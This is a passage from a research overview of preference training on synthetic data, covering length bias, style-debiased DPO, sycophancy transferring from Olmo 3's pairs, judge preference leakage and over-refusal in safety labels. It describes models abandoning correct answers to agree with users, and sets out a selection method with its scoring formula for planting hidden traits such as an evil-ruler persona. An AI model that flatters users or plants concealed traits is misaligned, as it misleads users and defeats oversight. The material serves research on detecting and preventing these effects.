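RewardBench ranks the earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model above the new 4-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model trained better policies. RewardBench 2 ranks all four reward models in the right order, but it separates those two by only 0.2 points, so their order could easily be luck. Four reward models from one developer are too few to validate a benchmark. The developers also took the training prompts from their own preference data, which may have favoured the newer models.

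Similar gains on RewardBench can come with very different gains in best-of-8 selection on AlpacaEval 2. RRM and causal decomposition each raised the RewardBench average by about 3.5 points. In the original RRM study, the length-corrected win rate of the answers the reward model picked rose by 10.8 points, from 36.9% to 47.7%. With causal decomposition it rose by only 1.6 points, from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the uncorrected win rate didn't change. The causal decomposition study had less length bias to remove because its starting reward model already picked much shorter answers, at about 1,700 characters compared with 3,100 in the RRM study.

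How much a reward model helps also depends on the policy it is used to train. Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter model improved the Qwen policy by almost six points but made the Llama policy worse than it had been after SFT. A benchmark gives each reward model one score, and that score can't predict both results.

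## What unintended traits do synthetic pairs pass on?

Synthetic pairs can pass on any trait that is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. Developers can find some of these traits, such as length, by measuring the answers, but others show up only when somebody tests the trained model.

### Length

*Olmo 3* reports that, before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of its judged pairs. In a fifth of the pairs ordered by model size, it was at least 564 tokens longer. Both kinds of pair favour longer answers, the first because judges tend to prefer them and the second because larger models tend to write them.

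The developers kept a chat or multi-turn pair only if its two answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. This filter made the trained model's answers much shorter but lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks such as MATH and AIME, where longer working helps. Staff who read the answers almost always preferred the shorter ones, so the developers accepted the lower scores.

After the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model trained on filtered pairs did better overall than the one trained on unfiltered pairs, and its scores rose more steadily. The developers suspect this is because reinforcement learning capped the smaller model's answers at about 8,000 tokens, so a concise model could fit in more useful work.

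Like LLM-jp-4's length filter, the 100-token limit can still leave a small but consistent bias. Another approach is to change the loss. DPO adds up log-ratios over all the tokens in an answer, so a long answer can build up a large total from tiny changes. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02. A chosen answer of 300 tokens gains 6 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens gains 2, so the chosen answer leads by 4 only because it is longer. SamPO, the method in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), compares the same number of randomly drawn tokens from each answer.

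### When the rejected answer is correct

Length is only one part of style. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) try to remove the effect of style as a whole, without listing its individual features. To teach a model facts from a small collection of documents, they first trained it on synthetic text about the documents, then made pairs with a reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

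By then the model could state many of the facts correctly. About two thirds of its rejected answers were correct on one dataset, and 85% on the other. When a rejected answer was correct, it differed from the preferred answer mainly in style, so plain DPO trained the model to avoid correct answers because of their phrasing.

Their method has a language model check each rejected answer against the reference answer or the source document. If the rejected answer is correct, the method swaps the labels and gives the pair a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. If two pairs in five have a wrong rejected answer, the weight is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The two unswapped pairs then push the model two units towards the reference style, and the three swapped pairs push it 3 × ⅔ = 2 units back. The style effects cancel, but the push towards correct facts remains.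 Dropping the three pairs instead would leave the style effect of the other two in place.

The table gives accuracy on QuALITY, which has questions about long stories, and AToKE, which has questions about facts that have changed over time. The QuALITY figures for the three preference methods come from the best checkpoint.

| Preference training | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 88.5% |
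| Plain DPO | 56.5% | 73.8% |
| SamPO | 57.3% | – |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

Plain DPO greatly lowered scores on AToKE, where most of the rejected answers were correct. The pattern was the same for two other base models. On QuALITY, correcting for length alone gave about a third of the improvement. Yamamoto and Kawahara also tried plain DPO after filtering out pairs whose rejected answers were correct, but none of the nine combinations of filter and learning rate added more than 0.6 points.

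The QuALITY gain is less certain than it looks in the table. Across three random seeds, the best checkpoints averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The cancellation is also exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. That assumption is reasonable when one source writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, but less so for a large pool of models. Training for too long also made the model start repeating itself, and by the end 14% of its answers looped until they hit the length limit.

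### A trait that no single pair shows

Sycophantic agreement means giving up a correct answer to agree with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that Olmo 3's preference data made this behaviour much more common, although the pairs contain no clear examples of it.

Their test is a short conversation in which a model answers a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the user then objects in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The researchers used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly. A model's sycophancy rate is the share of conversations in which it switches to a wrong answer, averaged over the 11 objections.

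For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, the rate was 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after reinforcement learning. Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage separately on each main part of its data. The rate was 21% with the judged pairs and 38% with the size-ordered pairs, in which the chosen response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B.

Only 4% of the pairs involve conversations with more than one turn. The researchers searched these for users correcting a fact and found 11 examples among about 260,000 pairs. In all 11, both answers did what the user asked, and the chosen one was simply better written.

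They also had a language model score every pair for agreement with the user's views. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time. Someone reading these pairs would expect them to make a model less sycophantic.

### The difference between the teachers

To find the source of the effect, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced the models that wrote the answers. They trained 15 new students on answers from different pairs of teachers in the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). The table gives some of the results, including those for the original pair. The student's sycophancy rate before DPO was 12.5%.

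| Chosen over rejected | Chosen teacher's rate | Rejected teacher's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B over 0.6B | 5.3% | 0.6% | 36.5% |
| Llama 8B over 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |
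| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |

In the first row, the student became almost three times as sycophantic as the more sycophantic teacher. The ratio formula can explain this, though imitation can't, because DPO learns how much more often the chosen source does something than the rejected source does. Qwen3 32B's odds of giving in are 26 times those of Qwen3 0.6B. If the formula applied with an exponent of 1, DPO would multiply the student's odds by 26 and raise its rate from 12.5% to 79%, about twice the observed 38.1%. With the labels reversed, it would divide the odds by 26 and lower the rate to 0.5%, close to the observed 0.6%.

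Even the close match may be luck, because the formula applies to one prompt at a time and the data contain almost no prompts in which a user objects. The student must have generalised from other differences between the teachers' answers, but nobody has identified which ones.

The R² also depends heavily on one teacher, Qwen3 0.6B. Without the six pairs that include it, the R² calculated from the published rates falls to about 0.18. The ten remaining pairs cover a much narrower range of ratios, which makes any relationship harder to see. But the two pairs that combine Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B contradict the explanation. The 14B model is slightly less sycophantic, yet preferring its answers doubled the student's rate of sycophancy, and rejecting them halved it.

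Learning to prefer larger models' answers may therefore increase sycophancy by itself. But the OLMo 2 pairs suggest that size isn't the whole explanation, because the smaller model in those pairs is more sycophantic, and learning to prefer its answers made the student more sycophantic. The teachers' own sycophancy may also contribute.

Reversing the labels isn't a practical remedy. The student trained to prefer Qwen3 0.6B's responses to Qwen3 32B's hardly ever gave in, but its accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 56% to 39%. Part of the drop came from long answers that were cut off before they named an option. Among answers the scorer could parse, accuracy was still only about 50%.

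### Contrast, filtering and the limits of the test

SFT on the chosen answers raised the sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the rise with DPO. Six other methods that learn from a contrast between good and bad answers (KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO) all gave rates between 32% and 45%, so the problem is not specific to DPO's loss. The figure for APO-down is unreliable because the trained model often failed to give a readable answer.

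Blank and colleagues then tried to find and remove the pairs responsible. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activity during the test conversations, and looked for pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in the same direction as that change. In earlier research, removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs this way had cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but here removing as many as 60,000 had little effect.

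Training on random subsets of the size-ordered pairs helps to explain why. The sycophancy rate was 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000, and 31% with 75,000, about the same as for the official DPO model. Removing 60,000 pairs from the full dataset leaves far more than 75,000, so filtering can work only if the effect is concentrated in the pairs it removes.

The study covers one behaviour, and all its student models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and come from the Olmo 3 or Tülu 3 recipes. Its test also measures only part of sycophancy. When the user named a specific wrong option, the Olmo 3 model already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, so DPO could hardly raise the rate, which was 96.7% afterwards. The test uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, so it can't distinguish sycophancy from a greater willingness to reconsider any answer. Testing questions that the model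 first got wrong would show whether it also corrects more of its mistakes.

### Selecting pairs to plant a trait

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, show that somebody can plant a hidden trait on purpose, just by choosing which pairs to keep from an ordinary dataset. They describe the trait in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. A language model then calculates how much this prompt would strengthen its preference for the chosen answer in each pair:

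score = [log P(chosen, with prompt) − log P(rejected, with prompt)] − [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)]

Logit-linear selection scores each preference pair by how much a system prompt raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, then keeps the pairs with the highest scores. For example, a system prompt that tells the model to reply in Spanish makes both answers in an English pair less likely. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected answer's by 6, the pair scores +1. A student trained on the selected pairs with no system prompt began to reply in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The method also gave students a preference for a particular animal and the persona of an evil ruler. Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes on the paper that the researchers first removed any examples directly related to the trait.

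This happens because many weak effects add up. Aden-Ali and colleagues treat each pair as a small push in a space of about 10,000 dimensions, where one direction represents the trait. A random push of length 1 moves the model only about 0.01 forwards or backwards along that direction. Over 10,000 random pairs, these movements mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. If someone keeps only pairs that push forwards, 10,000 of them add up to about 80. No single pair looks unusual, because each is only slightly related to the trait.

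The selected pairs also passed traits to students from other model families. In earlier research on subliminal learning, by contrast, students picked up a teacher's hidden trait from plain number sequences it generated, but Anthropic reported that this did not happen reliably when the student and teacher had different base models. Using an unrelated student may therefore protect against number sequences from a biased teacher, but not against selected preference pairs.

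Blank and colleagues tested whether this kind of selection could find the most sycophantic pairs in Olmo 3's size-ordered data. They compared students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs with students trained on 25,000 random ones. Selection raised the sycophancy rate by less than three points with the training settings that Aden-Ali and colleagues recommend, and did not raise it with Olmo 3's own settings. On Tulu 2.5, an older and more varied dataset, selection worked as expected.

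Both studies support the idea that weak effects add up, but they differ on whether choosing particular pairs matters. In a varied dataset, some pairs push towards a trait and others push away from it, so selection has a large effect. In fixed-pair data, the same two models write every pair, so most pairs may already push the same way. The system prompt that Blank and colleagues used for scoring may have described the behaviour poorly, which could also explain the weak result on Olmo 3's data. It raised the SFT model's rate of giving in by only 16 points, and a prompt that told the model to be extremely sycophantic raised it by less than one point.

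### Judges that share the bias

A judge is less likely to detect an unwanted trait in the finished model if it is related to the model that produced the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this problem preference leakage. They count two models as related if they are the same model, if one learned from the other or its output, or if they belong to the same family.

In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers used SFT to train a separate student on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students' answers in pairs on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

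The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favour their own students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, but Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. Each student's average win rate is then 50%, and each judge rates its own student 10 points above that average, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. The table gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks.

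| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the judges' preferences are symmetrical, as in the example, a score of 27.9% means that each judge gives its own student about 64% of the wins, while the other judge gives that student about 36%. This gap is enough to reverse the result of a comparison. The bias grew with the share of synthetic data in the training set and was largest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up repeated surface features, such as formatting, which a related judge then rewards.

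The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so if GPT-4o and Llama both reward the same irrelevant feature, it can be near zero despite their shared bias. Adding a second judge helps only if its preferences differ from those of the first.

The main experiment used SFT, but the bias also appeared with other training methods. With preference pairs, a related model can affect the result twice, first by ranking the pairs and then by grading the student. If the judge favours long introductions, it will choose answers that have them, DPO will make them more common, and the same judge will then score the student higher, which makes the flawed data look good. Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem for correctness, but they rarely measure tone, flattery or needless length.

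### What records reveal about wrong labels

If developers keep only the final label, they can't tell why a judge preferred one answer. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes a labelling system for safety data that stores each step. Llama 3.3 70B records ten facts about a prompt and its answer, such as the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these facts into a verdict, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which answer is preferred.

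Suppose a student asks why medieval sieges caused famine. The question involves violence, but it is historical and doesn't ask for a method, so the rules rank a helpful answer above a refusal. If the model wrongly records that the student asked for step-by-step instructions, the helpful answer counts as "harmful compliance" and the refusal as justified. This single error reverses the label, and it can be found in the record.

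In 291 of 481 pairs, the records showed that the model had described the same prompt differently depending on which answer it was reading. When Lyu and Rahmani had the model describe each prompt once, without an answer, and used that description for both answers, 65 of the 465 usable labels reversed. The new labels also differed from those the same model gave as an ordinary judge on 93 of the 443 pairs that both methods could label.

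These reversals show that the labels are unstable, but not which version is right. Lyu and Rahmani checked the recorded facts against the majority view of six people on 200 prompts. The model recorded a request for step-by-step instructions 43 times when most people saw none, and never missed one. It also recorded a teaching or research purpose 36 times when most people saw none, and missed one once. The first error makes refusals look more justified, while the second can make them look less justified.

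The model produced usable records for 96% of the prompts, but all eight failures were among the 22 prompts that involved harmful requests about self-harm. In those eight cases, it refused or offered support instead of filling in the record. A pipeline that silently drops such failures would lose data on one of the subjects where good labels matter most.

The reversed labels also affected training. Lyu and Rahmani used DPO to train Gemma 4 12B on the 465 pairs, then tested it on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The model refused 45.2% of these prompts before training, 43.8% after training with the original labels, and 40.8% after training with the new ones. It refused toxic prompts about as often with either set of labels. A program detected refusals from their wording, so the test doesn't show whether the other answers were safe or useful.

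Keeping a record makes a label reproducible but not necessarily correct, because a wrong fact will produce the same wrong label every time. But a developer can correct a recorded fact and recalculate every label that depends on it. Recording which model wrote each answer is also useful. Blank and colleagues couldn't calculate the average sycophancy of Tülu 3's teachers because its dataset doesn't identify the model behind each answer.

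### Which defences work?

When a developer can name and change a trait, the most direct defence is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in that trait. Crome, described in the previous section, places its ties under an unrelated question. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original prompt, so the model learns directly that the trait doesn't matter for that prompt. The winner of each tie is chosen at random.

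According to their earlier theory, a model learns a spurious feature if that feature is more common in the chosen answers or tends to accompany a real difference in quality. Adding more pairs from the same source preserves both patterns. Neither pattern is present in ties, where the two answers are equally good and equally likely to be chosen.

Some ties affect training much more than others. A tie's effect is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the two answers' DPO scores. This factor is zero when the model scores the answers equally, about 0.10 when the scores differ by 0.2, and about 0.76 when they differ by 2. Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the original data first, then select the ties where its scores differ most.

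They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommends hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age usually go with the better hotel in the training data. In the other, safe answers in the training data usually contain more emojis than unsafe ones. The test data reverses both patterns.

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties |
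|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Selection makes better use of a limited number of ties, but the emoji result is still far from perfect. The method also needs a way to change the trait without changing the answer's quality. This is easy for emojis, which can be deleted, but nobody knows what to change for sycophancy in Olmo 3's data, because the pairs show no obvious sign of it.

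A developer can instead choose teachers that behave similarly on the trait, as Blank and colleagues recommend. They suggest having a judge select answers from a large pool of models. The original judged data for Tülu 3 lowered its sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, while answers from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B to the same prompts raised it to 27.0%. The method is less reliable on Olmo 3, whose judged pairs still raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. If the better models in a pool are also more sycophantic, a judge that picks the better answers will favour the sycophantic models.

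A hidden trait may also be detectable from the dataset as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) introduces SALVE, a method that searches for a written prompt describing what the data would teach. On preference pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, with random pairs as a control, SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the planted trait. Because the test used deliberately selected data, it doesn't establish that SALVE would have found the sycophancy in Olmo 3's ordinary training pairs.

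The most dependable check is to test the model for specific behaviours before and after preference training. Blank and colleagues' test conversations have known correct answers, so they can be scored without a judge, and they revealed a change that reading the pairs would have missed. Running the same test on the teachers could warn a developer before any pairs are generated, although the two mid-sized Qwen3 models show that the warning can be wrong.
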